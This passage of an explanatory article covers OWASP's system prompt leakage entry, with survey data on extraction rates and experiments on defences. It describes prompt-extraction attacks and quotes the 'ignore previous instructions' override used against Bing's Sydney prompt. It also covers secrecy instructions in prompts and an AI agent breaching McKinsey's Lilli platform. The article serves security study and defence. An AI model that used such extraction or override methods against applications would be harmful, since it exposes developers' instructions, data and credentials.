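# System Prompt Leakage (LLM07:2025) in the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications

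## What the OWASP entry says and why it was added

System prompt leakage (LLM07:2025) is the seventh of ten security risks in the 2025 edition of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. The list covers software that companies build around large language models (LLMs), the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The developer usually writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's messages and tells the model how to behave. Users normally can't see it. The prompt leaks when someone gets the application to reveal its wording or substance, which security researchers call prompt extraction. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* mainly advises developers not to treat the prompt as a secret or as a security control. OWASP published a newer edition in August 2026, in which the category has the broader name Hidden Context Exposure, according to Real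 Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

### OWASP and the making of the 2025 list

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is an online community, backed by a US non-profit foundation, that publishes free guidance and tools for software security. Its first "Top 10" list, published in the early 2000s, covered the main risks to web applications. Steve Wilson, who leads the LLM project, describes this history in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a chapter of his O'Reilly book on LLM security. He writes that the original list served developers who had little or no idea how to build a secure website. Wilson later showed that list's author a draft list for LLMs without mentioning that a machine had generated most of it.

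The LLM project published version 1.0 in August 2023 and a revision that October. OWASP (2024) released the 2025 edition in November 2024. That edition dropped model theft and added two categories, one for system prompt leakage and one for vectors and embeddings, the numerical representations of text that many applications use to look up relevant documents.

Project members chose the entries largely by voting. OWASP's June 2024 newsletter listed 34 candidates for a ballot running from 16 to 30 June. Two concerned system prompts. "System Prompt Leakage" covered disclosure of the prompt's text and any sensitive information in it, while "Bypassing System Instructions Using System Prompt Leakage" covered what an attacker could then make the model do. In the July newsletter, its editor, Krishna Sankar, reported that system prompt exploits had become more important to voters, but he thought the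 project could probably handle them by adding to three existing entries.

By October 2024, the project had narrowed the field to 12 candidates. In OWASP's newsletter that month, Sankar asked members to pick ten by October 15 and named system prompt leakage among the key new entries. It placed seventh in the 2025 list, which is ordered by criticality, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI*.

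A ballot like this records what practitioners worry about, so seventh place is weak evidence of how often prompts leak or how much damage follows. The project also invited organisations to contribute data, and Wilson described the process as a mix of brainstorming, voting and feedback from people working on LLM security. In comments that Sankar collected for OWASP's November 2024 newsletter, Wilson said that the most important thing was to describe each entry so that people understood why they should worry, and that some overlap between entries had never bothered him.

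### What a system prompt is and why a model can repeat it

A shop's support assistant might have a system prompt that gives it a name, lists the products it may discuss and tells it to pass complaints to a human. Each time a customer writes, the application combines those instructions, the conversation so far and the new message into a single text and sends it to the model. Everything the model reads when producing a reply is its context window. The model then continues the text piece by piece, each time choosing something likely to come next. An essay in the AI Incident Database compares this to improvised theatre, in which an actor accepts a premise and builds on it. The chatbot's premise includes the system prompt, which the user has not seen.

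This arrangement is why a system prompt is so hard to keep hidden. Conventional software can keep a secret in a database, behind code that checks who is asking for it. A model has no such check between it and its instructions, because it has to read them to follow them. Once they are in the context window, the model can copy them into a reply, much as it can quote the user's last message. Developers often add a line telling the model to keep its instructions confidential. This makes a refusal more likely, but the instructions are still in the context window, where the model can copy them.

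Companies can train a model to give the system prompt priority and to refuse requests to reveal it. OWASP accepts that such training can be effective but objects that it cannot guarantee the behaviour every time. The writer of a personal security site, jinnu92, goes further and argues that a model has no built-in mechanism for treating the developer's text as more privileged than the user's. That claim is too strong as a description of how models behave, given what training can do.

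Attackers usually exploit the gap through prompt injection, which is input that makes a model act against its developer's instructions. In the simplest form, the user tells the model to ignore the earlier text and then asks what that text was. Prompt injection is the first entry on the list, and OWASP (2024) names system prompt disclosure as a possible result in the full 2025 document.

### The argument of the entry

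OWASP defines the risk as the possibility that a system prompt may contain sensitive information that users were not meant to discover, which an attacker can use in further attacks. Developers cannot count on the prompt staying hidden, so it should not contain credentials. A credential is anything that gives access to another system, such as a password, an API key (a code that identifies one program to another) or a database connection string.

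An example shows why the system prompt is not a security control. Suppose a company's internal assistant can access payroll data, and its system prompt tells the model to show salaries only to managers. Access to the salaries then depends on the model's output. Ordinary software controls access by tracking who has logged in (session management) and looking up what that person may do (authorization). The model has only the text it is given, so an employee who convinces it that he is a manager gets the salaries without needing to see the prompt. The weakness therefore exists whether the prompt is secret or public.

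OWASP's main conclusion is that "disclosure of the system prompt itself does not present the real risk". If a password leaks, the underlying fault is that someone stored it in the prompt. If an attacker exploits a leaked list of roles and permissions, the fault is that the application relied on the model to enforce them. OWASP therefore recommends keeping sensitive data out of the prompt, not relying on the prompt for strict control of behaviour, putting guardrails outside the model and enforcing security rules independently of it.

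OWASP also argues that attackers who never see the system prompt's exact wording will almost certainly work out many of its guardrails and formatting restrictions by using the application. For example, a user might ask a travel assistant for medical advice, legal advice and a poem about a rival airline, and note which requests it refuses and how it words each refusal. After enough attempts, the user would know roughly what the rules are.

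OWASP offers no measurements to support this, but it is plausible for any rule that shapes the replies. It is much less plausible for a database password that sits in the prompt and never affects ordinary conversations. An attacker couldn't deduce that password from the assistant's behavior and would have to extract the text. The possibility of inference is therefore a reason not to rely on hiding the wording of rules to protect them, but developers should remove credentials because of the risk of extraction.

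### Four kinds of exposure and two attack scenarios

OWASP sorts the contents of a risky prompt into four kinds. One of them, "sensitive functionality", covers some details that are much more dangerous to expose than others. API keys, database credentials and user tokens can give whoever holds them direct access to another system, while details of the system's architecture only help an attacker find a way in. OWASP gives the example of a prompt that names the type of database behind a tool, which would let an attacker prepare an SQL injection, where database commands are hidden in an input. That attack still needs a flaw in the code that handles the input, so knowing the type of database mostly saves guesswork.

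Internal rules, such as the transaction limits in a bank's chatbot, reveal how an organisation makes decisions. OWASP warns that attackers could use this knowledge to get past the limits. This is possible only where the model alone applies them. If the bank's own software rejects any transfer above the limit, knowing the figure doesn't help a customer exceed it. OWASP also describes these rules as information to keep confidential, which is somewhat inconsistent with its advice, given just before, that developers should not consider the prompt a secret.

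Filtering criteria specify what the model should refuse. In OWASP's sample, the model must answer "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request" whenever a user asks about another user. OWASP does not explain the harm of leaking these criteria, but someone who knows what triggers the refusal can look for a phrasing that avoids it. Knowing the stock reply also helps them tell whether the assistant is following a rule or lacks the information.

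The remaining kind is the disclosure of permissions and user roles. A prompt might mention that an administrator's account can modify every user's records. This gives an attacker a target for privilege escalation, which means gaining rights their account should not have. Whether the attempt succeeds depends again on what checks the role. If ordinary code does, the attacker learns that the role exists but does not gain its rights.

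OWASP then describes two attacks. In one, the system prompt contains credentials for a tool that the model uses, and an attacker extracts the prompt and uses the credentials for other purposes. Once the attacker has working credentials, they no longer need the chatbot, so the model cannot prevent the damage by refusing later requests.

In the other attack, the system prompt forbids offensive content, external links and code execution. The attacker extracts the prompt, then writes a prompt injection that bypasses those prohibitions and gains remote code execution, the ability to run programs on somebody else's machine. Extraction plays a smaller part here because, although it reveals exactly which instructions to defeat, the attacker could have tried the injection without it. The attack also depends on the application being able to run code, with little more than a sentence in the prompt to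 prevent it. OWASP has this design error in mind when it calls disclosure a secondary matter.

### Why OWASP added it

When OWASP (2024) announced the new edition, it said it had added the entry because of real-world exploits and strong demand from the community. It wrote that many applications "assumed prompts were securely isolated", but recent incidents had shown that developers could not safely assume that the information in prompts stayed secret. The announcement did not identify the incidents. Wilson told Infosecurity Magazine that the biggest development in the new list was a different entry, the one on vectors and embeddings.

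The best-known case was by then almost two years old. In February 2023 Microsoft opened a limited test of a chatbot for its search engine Bing. TechSpot's *Microsoft's Bing chatbot AI is susceptible to several types of "prompt injection" attacks* (2023) describes how, about a day after the first users got access, a Stanford student named Kevin Liu told the chatbot to ignore previous instructions and got it to recite its rules. According to The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"*, the data scientist Riley Goodside had already demonstrated the method on the model GPT-3 in September 2022, and the blogger Shawn Wang had used it to expose the prompts of the writing assistant Notion AI.

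Willison (2023), the programmer who gave prompt injection its name, reproduced some of the lines that Liu obtained. Under these rules, the chatbot had the internal alias "Sydney", which it was not to disclose, and it had to decline if a user asked for its rules, described in the prompt as "anything above this line" and as confidential. The phrase shows how little separated the rules from the conversation. Both were parts of one text, and an instruction in that text was supposed to keep the rules private. Microsoft's director of communications, Caitlin Roulston, soon confirmed that the rules were real and called them "part of an evolving list of controls", according to BGR, which relayed a report in The Verge. The leak revealed a codename and a set of rules about behaviour, which embarrassed Microsoft but did not open any other system to an attacker.

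A broader group of cases followed when OpenAI let customers build custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, with their own instructions and uploaded files. The security company Adversa AI showed that users could trick these GPTs into revealing their prompts, the names of the APIs they used, and the metadata and contents of uploaded documents (InfoQ, 2024). OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities. Leaking a document's contents is more serious than leaking a list of the chatbot's rules, since the builder may not have expected any user to read the document in full.

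Caitlin Hathaway, a search-marketing strategist, built a GPT for analysing reviews without taking the recommended precautions. A stranger wrote to tell her they had read its instructions. According to Tech.co, the stranger took nothing and only wanted to warn her. These cases support OWASP's claim that developers were wrong to think their prompts were isolated. They provide weaker support for the entry's scenarios, in which a leak leads to stolen access or to code running on a company's machines.

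The entry's list of references has the same limitation. Two of its five links lead to public collections of extracted prompts, and two lead to individual leaks, including the prompt for OpenAI's voice mode. The fifth leads to material from Prompt Security, a vendor that was also among the project's first sponsors. Public collections of extracted prompts have kept growing. *Your System Prompt Will Leak*, by the software engineer Tian Pan, describes one on GitHub that covers Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Perplexity and several coding tools. Its maintainers update it as new versions appear.

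A collection of this sort is good evidence that people can extract prompts from well-funded products, and can do it again after the vendor changes the model. It also lets developers see what large companies put in their instructions. It cannot show how often extraction succeeds, because contributors don't post their failed attempts. A model can also invent a convincing system prompt when pressed for one, so the accuracy of a posted prompt is uncertain unless the vendor confirms it, as Microsoft did with Sydney. The collection also doesn't show what anyone did with the prompts afterwards. Pan suggests that prompt extraction appears in few incident reports because nobody files one. That is quite possible, since an extraction can look like an ordinary conversation in a company's logs, so the scarcity of documented harm is poor evidence of whether extraction does harm.

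## Evidence from deployed applications: how often prompts leak and what they reveal

Measuring how often prompt extraction works requires choosing a set of applications in advance, trying each one and counting the failures as well as the successes. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) did this for 1,200 public applications across six platforms. Earlier studies had usually covered only one platform.

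### A survey of six platforms

The platforms were OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and services from Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent for building AI agents. The team picked 200 applications from each, varying in popularity, function and category. On the GPT Store and Poe, an application is mostly a system prompt added to a third party's model. The other four platforms also let builders attach tools and multi-step workflows. Yang and colleagues identify the platforms in their results only by the letters A to F.

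The researchers took their extraction queries from public security communities and sent each one ten times, because a model can answer the same message differently. They couldn't see the original system prompts, which made it hard to tell a real one from an invented one. Where they could reach the developer, they asked whether the output matched the original. Otherwise, they counted an application as leaking only if at least seven of the ten runs returned consistent content and two researchers, reading the logs separately, both judged it a leak.

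By this standard, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications (88.7%) leaked their prompts. The rate ranged from 81.0% on platform D to 93.5% on platform F. The sample included 200 applications from each platform, whatever its size, so the overall figure weights the platforms equally rather than by number of users.

The seven-in-ten rule could make the count too low or too high. It excludes prompts that leak only occasionally, even though an attacker needs to succeed just once. But it could also count a guess as a leak, because a model might produce the same plausible guess ten times, especially if the application's name and description make most of its instructions easy to guess. Yang and colleagues notified 368 developers but don't report how many of the 1,064 leaks developers confirmed. Even so, nearly half of the leaks would have to be false to bring the rate below 50%.

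### What the leaked prompts held

The team then sorted the leaked prompts by content. Its percentages are of the 1,064 applications that leaked, not all 1,200. Multiplying each percentage by 1,064 gives the approximate numbers below. The categories overlap because every leaked prompt contained functional logic.

| Contents of the prompt | Share of leaking applications | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
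| Functional logic | 100% | 1,064 |
| Workflow details | 5.1% | 54 |
| Knowledge-base content | 4.7% | 50 |
| Developers' personal data | 2.9% | 31 |
| Access secrets | 1.6% | 17 |
| Internal defence rules | 0.8% | 8 or 9 |

Functional logic means the application's tasks and operating rules. Nearly any system prompt contains these, so the 100% is unsurprising, but they can be enough for someone to copy the application. Workflow details include the names of tools and the inputs they take, and knowledge-base content includes private documents. Personal data, including developers' phone numbers and home addresses, turned up almost twice as often as access secrets, but it isn't among OWASP's four kinds of exposure. The internal defence rules came mainly from platform A and were instructions to the underlying model on how to resist attacks.

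OWASP's warning about credentials applies most directly to the access secrets, which about 17 applications had (1.4% of those tested). The number with usable credentials may be smaller, because the team counted private API addresses and system identifiers as access secrets along with API keys. An attacker can use an address to send a request, but the address may not be enough to get the request accepted. Roughly 60 times as many prompts leaked without an access secret as with one.

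One of the 17 was a popular travel planner. Its developer had put a key for Amap, a Chinese map service, in the system prompt so that the model could request routes. Anyone who extracted the prompt could have used Amap on the developer's account. The developer cancelled the key after hearing from the researchers. This matches the leak in OWASP's credential scenario, but Yang and colleagues don't report that anyone misused the key. Many of the developers who replied were surprised that users could extract their prompts, and some removed personal information from their prompts.

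### Whether secrecy instructions help

About 52% of the leaking applications (some 553) had a prompt that told the model to keep its instructions secret. Yang and colleagues conclude that such instructions offer limited protection. The instructions certainly don't guarantee secrecy, but measuring how much they help would require comparing leak rates with and without them. The researchers couldn't make that comparison because they never saw the prompts of the 136 applications that didn't leak.

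The survey doesn't show whether a secrecy instruction helps, because we don't know how many of the 136 applications that didn't leak had one. If all of them did, 80% of the applications with an instruction leaked (553 of 689), compared with every application without one. If none did, every application with an instruction leaked, compared with 79% of the rest. So at least four-fifths of the applications with an instruction leaked.

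*Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (Wei, Xue and co-authors, 2025) tested 10,000 custom GPTs between July and October 2024. The researchers first asked each GPT directly for its instructions. If it refused, they disguised the request, and if that failed too, they tried to reconstruct the instructions over a longer conversation. Direct requests worked on 9,515 GPTs and disguised ones on another 378. The paper reports an overall success rate of 98.8%.

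They had no original prompts to check against either, so they extracted the instructions of 500 GPTs three times, using different requests, and found that about 80% of the GPTs gave nearly identical instructions each time. They also rebuilt 50 GPTs from instructions that had been harder to extract. The copies' answers resembled the originals' about as closely as two answers from the same original resembled each other.

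According to Wei and Xue, 2,157 of the GPTs had a secrecy statement in their instructions, and 77.5% of these disclosed their instructions when asked directly. The other 485 did not. Only 485 GPTs in the whole sample withheld their instructions, so all 7,843 without a secrecy statement must have disclosed theirs. When the researchers disguised their requests, the disclosure rate among GPTs with a secrecy statement rose to 95%.

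This comparison has weaknesses. It counts the 107 GPTs that never disclosed their original text as having a secrecy statement, which could only have been inferred. Some GPTs left out the secrecy statement when they disclosed everything else, so the group "without" one may include a few that had it. Builders who wrote a statement may also have taken more care in other ways. Still, it is plausible that a secrecy instruction stops some casual requests but does little against someone who keeps trying.

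### Other tests of custom GPTs

Custom GPTs have leaked their system prompts at high rates since the first weeks after their launch. *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* (2023) reported that most of the GPTs tested exposed their prompts almost completely. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) found leakage in about 92% of 14,904 custom GPTs.

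*An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (Wu, Wu and Zheng, 2025) tested the 96 most popular GPTs, at a time when GPTs ran on models including GPT-4o and GPT-5. A single basic request got 80.2% of them to disclose their prompts. The researchers tried twelve other methods on the 19 that had refused, and the best of these worked on 16, so at least 93 of the 96 disclosed their prompts to one method or another. Three well-known older methods failed on all 19, and Wu and colleagues think this is probably because OpenAI had trained its models against them. Such training evidently helped somewhat, but it didn't carry over to less familiar methods.

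The samples, methods and definitions of success differ too much for these percentages to show a trend. Neither Wei and Xue nor Wu and colleagues report how many prompts contained credentials, so the Zhejiang survey is the only source for the 1.6% figure.

### What app stores can show about company systems

App-store studies show that commercial models, even with whatever protection the platform adds, will often repeat their instructions to users. A company that builds on the same models should expect the same tendency, but it has more ways to contain it because, unlike the builder of a custom GPT, it controls the software around the model. It can check replies before they go out and limit who may use the assistant.

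The contents of prompts may differ even more. A company's assistant may work with customer records or internal databases, so its prompt could describe more sensitive systems than a hobbyist's. The GPT Store gives builders a separate setting for authenticating to outside services, so they don't need to put a key in the instructions. A company that writes its own software must decide where to keep its keys, and its choice may be safer or riskier. The 1.6% could therefore be too high or too low for company systems.

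Mobile apps offer a partial check, because their developers usually build the connection to the model themselves. *LM-Scout* (Ibrahim, Tuncay et al., 2025) examined 181 Android apps that used language models. Of these, 24 added the system prompt on the user's phone. The researchers could read the prompt in 22 of the 24 from the app's network traffic, without tricking the model. The other two ran the model on the phone, so they sent no such traffic.

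Another 58 apps kept their prompts on a server, and Ibrahim and colleagues extracted 34 of these (59%) through the model. That rate is well below those for custom GPTs, but many apps allowed only a few free queries, and a more persistent attacker might have extracted more. They also found 11 apps that exposed their credentials for the model provider. Those credentials were in the app or its traffic, so removing every secret from the system prompt would not have protected them.

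Security companies that test clients' systems have more relevant data but publish little of it. BreachLock's *2026 Penetration Testing Intelligence Report* (2026) ranks prompt injection as the most common OWASP risk in the AI applications its testers examined, found in 28% of them. If the testers recorded prompt leakage separately, they found it in at most 28% of the applications. Better protection may partly explain why this is lower than the survey's 88.7%, but testers also leave out leaks they consider harmless. Cobalt's *State of LLM Application Security Report* lists ordinary flaws such as SQL injection among the top findings from such tests.

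### Leaks through ordinary software faults

An attacker may be able to obtain a system prompt without querying the model. Open WebUI is a chat interface for language models that organisations run on their own servers. An administrator can write a system prompt for each model. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2741* (2026), when an ordinary user logged in, the program requested a list of available models, and the server's response included the administrator's prompts. The user could read them by looking at the data the browser had already received.

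The flaw scored 6.5 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard severity scale, and the developers fixed it in version 0.8.9. *CVE-2026-45351 Detail* (2026), its entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), classifies it as exposure of sensitive information to an unauthorised person. This kind of fix can be complete because ordinary code can omit the prompt from every response.

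Open WebUI had a second flaw with nearly the same result. Users who had permission to use a shared model could also read its system prompt. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45387* (2026) gives this flaw a score of only 4.3. The two flaws have identical ratings except for loss of confidentiality, which is "high" for the first and "low" for the second. The scores therefore differ because of a judgment about how much a prompt's secrecy matters. The second advisory classifies the flaw as a security issue because users "may consider their system prompt confidential".

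In February 2026, the security firm CodeWall used an AI agent to attack Lilli, the consultancy McKinsey's internal AI platform. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, the agent used an SQL injection to get into the production database, which held 95 system prompts and millions of chat messages. It could change the prompts as well as read them. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* points out that an attacker could have silently altered how the assistant behaved for 43,000 users. That would be worse than a leak, and keeping the prompts secret would not prevent it.

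McKinsey said that it fixed the faults within hours and that an outside investigation found no evidence of unauthorised access to client data. D'Angelo, who co-founded the AI-testing company Promptfoo, reports this reply in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*. D'Angelo notes that CodeWall never published its exact inputs, and classes the case as a failure of application security rather than of the model.

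### Disclosure and demonstrated harm

Alshehri (2024), in *CyRC Vulnerability Advisory*, found that users of EmailGPT, a browser extension for writing emails in Gmail, could make its model reveal the system prompt or carry out unrelated requests. The flaw is listed publicly as CVE-2024-5184. Alshehri, a researcher at the security company Black Duck, warned of stolen intellectual property, disruption of the service and large bills for the developer, who paid the model provider for each request. Disruption and large bills would result from repeated requests, which don't require knowledge of the prompt. Black Duck tried to contact the developers three times, got no reply and advised people to remove the software.

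These were possible harms, and an assessment in MITRE's *Prompt Injection in EmailGPT* (2024), dated the day after Black Duck's advisory, lists exploitation as "none" and technical impact as "partial". Sources disagree on the flaw's severity. Black Duck rated it 6.5, while *CVE-2024-5184* (2024), a listing by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives it 9.1, which counts as critical.

Yang and colleagues cite the coding assistant Windsurf as evidence that leaks can lead to further damage. An attacker could use what its prompt revealed to abuse a tool for reading web addresses and steal configuration files containing secrets. The leak revealed an existing weakness, the tool's inadequate protection.

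Copying is a more direct harm, because for many custom GPTs the instructions are most of the product. Among the prompts they had extracted, Wei and Xue found 12 pairs of GPTs from different builders with identical instructions. Ten of those pairs were no longer accessible in the store. Identical text suggests copying, but it doesn't show whether one builder extracted the other's prompt or both took it from a public source.

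## The recommended mitigations and the experiments that test them

A company can make a leak less likely or limit the damage it would do. OWASP's four recommendations mostly aim to limit the damage, while most of the published experiments test ways to make leaks less likely.

### The four recommendations in practice

OWASP advises developers to keep sensitive data out of the system prompt and to store it in systems that the model does not directly access. Its examples of sensitive data include API keys, database names, user roles and the application's permission structure.

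In the travel planner whose prompt contained a key for a map service, a developer can do this by moving the key to a separate program, the tool service. The prompt then mentions only that the model can request a route. When a user wants directions, the model writes a request containing the start and the destination. The tool service checks the request, adds the key, calls the map company and returns the route. The model never receives the key, so nobody can extract it through the conversation. OWASP recommends the same arrangement in its entry on prompt injection, where it tells developers to give the application its own API tokens and handle these functions in code.

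Moving the key doesn't stop a user from requesting thousands of routes at the developer's expense, so the tool service should also limit requests. It must keep the key out of its error messages too, because the model may read them.

OWASP also recommends against relying on the system prompt for strict control of behaviour, because prompt injection can "alter the system prompt". An injection usually leaves the prompt's text unchanged and alters how the model responds to it, but the developer loses control either way. For example, if an assistant must never send links, ordinary code can remove them from every reply. The developer can still use the prompt to tell the model not to write links, which will make the replies read better.

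OWASP also recommends external guardrails, preferably an independent system that inspects the model's output. Such a system might compare each reply with a list of forbidden strings, which is a deterministic check, or use a second model to judge whether the reply breaks a rule, though that model can make mistakes.

Finally, OWASP says developers must not delegate critical controls, such as authorization, to the model. These controls should be deterministic and auditable. Where tasks need different levels of access, OWASP recommends separate agents, each with the least privilege its task requires. A company could give employees a payroll agent that can read only the logged-in employee's record, and give payroll staff another with wider access. The login system would decide which agent a person reaches. An employee might get the first agent to try to look up a colleague's salary, but the database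 would reject the request.

### A bank chatbot built three ways

The prompt in OWASP's bank chatbot example sets each user's transaction limit at $5,000 per day. OWASP warns that attackers who learn the limit can exceed it, but whether they can depends on how the system is designed. Suppose a customer asks to transfer $7,000 under each of three designs.

**The limit is only in the prompt.** OWASP's warning is correct for this design, because the payment service carries out any transfer that the model requests. The model would normally refuse the $7,000 transfer, but it goes through if the customer persuades the model to make an exception. A leak gives the customer the exact wording of the rule, which might help with the persuasion. It also reveals the limit, although a helpful assistant would probably mention that when refusing. A customer who knows the limit can easily get around it by sending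 $3,500 in each of two conversations. The model cannot detect that these transfers add up to $7,000 unless the application shows it the day's transfers.

**The prompt also tells the model to keep the limit secret.** The customer may get a refusal without an explanation, but could estimate the limit by trying different amounts. If the prompt leaks, the secrecy instruction makes no difference, because the payment service still does whatever the model requests. The instruction also prevents honest customers from finding out why the assistant refused their transfers.

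The payment service enforces the $5,000 daily transfer limit. It identifies the customer from the login, adds up the day's transfers and rejects any that would take the total above the limit. It rejects a $7,000 transfer even if the customer persuades the model to request it, and it rejects the second of two $3,500 transfers. The prompt can still include the limit so that the assistant can explain it, because a leak would reveal only a number that the bank could publish on its website.

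OWASP's warning is wrong for this last design, as long as the code is correct, because the service takes the customer's identity from the login. If the service took it from the model's request instead, an attacker might get the model to name somebody else's account, so the warning applies to a bank that has ignored OWASP's advice about authorization.

### Defences that hide the prompt

The easiest way to hide a prompt is to tell the model to keep it secret. The six-platform survey could not show how much this helps, but *Just Ask* (2026) reports a controlled comparison on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast. The researchers knew the real prompts and measured how closely the extracted text matched their meaning.

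A simple secrecy instruction reduced this similarity by 6.0% on average, but for Claude Opus 4.5 it rose slightly, from 0.600 to 0.616. A much longer instruction, which described known attacks and how to respond to them, reduced the average by 18.4%, from 0.719 to 0.587. Even with the longer instruction, attackers still recovered text fairly close to the original.

Yang and colleagues, who ran the six-platform survey, also built a benchmark called LeakBench to compare more elaborate defences. It contains 50 system prompts based on real ones, about 5,000 ordinary user requests, and 200 extraction attempts for each of three small open models. The attempts consist of queries that circulate in online communities, handcrafted attacks from earlier research, and algorithmically optimised queries.

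The team tested seven defences. Another language model scored how much of the prompt leaked and how good the answers to ordinary requests were, both on a scale from 1 to 10. The results for Llama-3.1-8B show the trade-off:

| Defence | Method | Leakage (lower is better) | Answer quality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Insertion | Extra text in the prompt | 6.02 | 7.13 |
| Repeated Prefix | Extra text in the prompt | 5.63 | 7.42 |
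| Fake Prompt | Extra text in the prompt | 6.20 | 7.21 |
| Only Local Lookup | Extra text in the prompt | 7.09 | 7.59 |
| PromptKeeper | Statistical check of replies | 5.85 | 5.57 |
| PromptObfuscation | Learned numbers replace the text | 1.12 | 5.34 |
| SysVec | Learned numbers replace the text | 1.11 | 4.36 |

The four defences that add text preserve answer quality but allow a lot of leakage. PromptKeeper did better on the other two models, with leakage scores of about 2.5, but its answer quality on them was only 4.0 and 4.5. Yang and colleagues explain that it relies on ordinary replies being statistically similar, so it flags many varied but harmless replies as leaks. PromptObfuscation and SysVec hide the prompt well because the model no longer has the prompt's text to copy, but they learn its effects from a limited set of examples and lose some of its detailed rules.

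### Attention drift and AREA

Yang and colleagues also investigated why secrecy instructions fail. A language model gives different weights, called attention, to different parts of the earlier text as it produces each piece of a reply. The team measured the average attention on the secrecy instruction (A_def) and on the attacker's message (A_adv), then calculated the instruction's share:

A_def / (A_def + A_adv)

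Yang and colleagues tested 200,000 combinations of system prompt, instruction and attack on each model. The instruction's share of attention tended to be lower when an attack succeeded, even at the very start of the reply. They call this shift "attention drift".

They trace it to how a model calculates attention. Because the model is composing an answer to the user, the attacker's words tend to get slightly higher match scores than the secrecy instruction does. A function called softmax converts these scores into attention weights. Softmax is exponential, so it turns a small advantage in the scores into a larger one in attention.

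This account is plausible, but the measurements show only a correlation. Low attention to the instruction might cause the leak, or it might be a sign that the model is already complying with the attacker.

The team's defence, AREA (Attention Re-Anchoring), is meant to counteract the drift. It places a soft prompt, a short sequence of trained numbers, directly after the secrecy instruction. Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts these numbers to increase attention to the instruction, produce a fixed refusal when someone attempts extraction, and keep ordinary answers close to what they were before.

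On Llama-3.1-8B, AREA had a leakage score of 1.40, compared with 6.14 for an ordinary secrecy instruction. Its answer quality was slightly lower, at 7.13 versus 7.64. SysVec leaked slightly less than AREA on all three models, but its answers were much worse, so AREA is the best compromise in these tests. This result doesn't establish whether attention drift causes leaks, because AREA's training also directly teaches the model to refuse.

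AREA needs about nine minutes of training on a powerful processor for each system prompt, with access to the model's weights. AREA therefore suits a platform that runs its own model better than a company that pays to use someone else's.

It also weakened under a persistent attack. In one test, an automated attacker revised its queries up to 90 times, and the researchers kept the queries whose responses came closest to the real prompt. Similarity in meaning rose to about 0.67. A real attacker couldn't select queries this way without already having the prompt, so this is a worst case. Most of what leaked was paraphrase, which would be enough to reveal a bank's transfer limit but not a usable API key.

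### Checks outside the model

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment closer to OWASP's advice on external guardrails. The researchers put three invented secrets in a system prompt for Gemini 2.5 Pro and turned off the model's built-in safety filters. An AI attacker then sent ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds, learning from the replies.

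Every defence that relied on the model following instructions eventually failed when used alone. Simple security instructions lasted 49 rounds, and the most durable of these defences, which repeated the security rules at both ends of the prompt, lasted 277. A filter on incoming messages failed after 39 rounds. An output filter that blocked replies containing text from the prompt had no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks, half of which were run with the other defences also in place.

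This result is less impressive because the filter and the scoring both looked for exact text from the prompt. A secret that the model reworded or encoded could pass the filter without counting as a leak, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. They also report no tests with ordinary customers' messages, so it is unclear how often the filter would block a legitimate reply, such as one explaining the bank's transfer limit.

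All the other defences combined, without the output filter, protected all three secrets by the same exact-match standard, which complicates the team's conclusion that only output filtering held. Against this combination, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst score was 0.10. One exact secret would have scored 0.30, so these leaks contained only the assistant's name or fragments of its instructions. Most of the team works for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing. Their advice nevertheless includes moving credentials into backend services so that the model never sees them, which would make the filter less important.

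*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found more leakage through output filtering when it also measured similarity in meaning. The paper tested two automated attacks on four open models (GPT-2, Falcon3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5). Even when a filter removed leaked text from the replies, the similarity between the recovered and real prompts was between 0.33 and 0.63.

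Their own defence, AdvGuard, inspects incoming messages for patterns across a session, since a series of harmless-looking questions can add up to an extraction attempt. AdvGuard's tests include attack messages from a 2024 study of leakage over several turns by Agarwal and colleagues.

AdvGuard first checks each message on its own. It then links the message to the most similar earlier one in the session, if they are similar enough. Repeated rewordings of the same request form a cluster. A statistical test picks out unusually large clusters, and a small neural network uses their structure to classify each one as a likely attack or likely ordinary follow-up questions.

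When Nayan and colleagues mixed attacks with ordinary requests, AdvGuard caught 91–100% of the attack messages and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the harmless ones. Against the two automated attacks, the full prompt appeared in the recovered text 1–9% of the time with AdvGuard, down from 74–98% without it. PromptKeeper did about as well but, unlike AdvGuard, needs access to the model's replies.

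These results may not carry over to a busy public service. In the mixed tests, one message in ten was an attack. If only one in a thousand were, a false-alarm rate of 3.4% would produce about 34 false alarms for every real attack. AdvGuard also analyzes a cluster only once it has 30 messages. Until then, it relies on checking individual messages, and many custom GPTs disclosed their prompts after a single request. An attacker could also spread the messages across several accounts, which the tests did not cover.

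### How newer models perform

Most of these defences were tested on small or old models, so the results may understate how well current models can keep a secret. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) covered a much wider range, testing 363 models from OpenRouter, a service that provides access to models from many companies. The list of models was fixed on 6 October 2026. Each model received a random 16-character code in its system prompt and an instruction never to reveal it. An AI agent, guided by a researcher, then tried to obtain the code.

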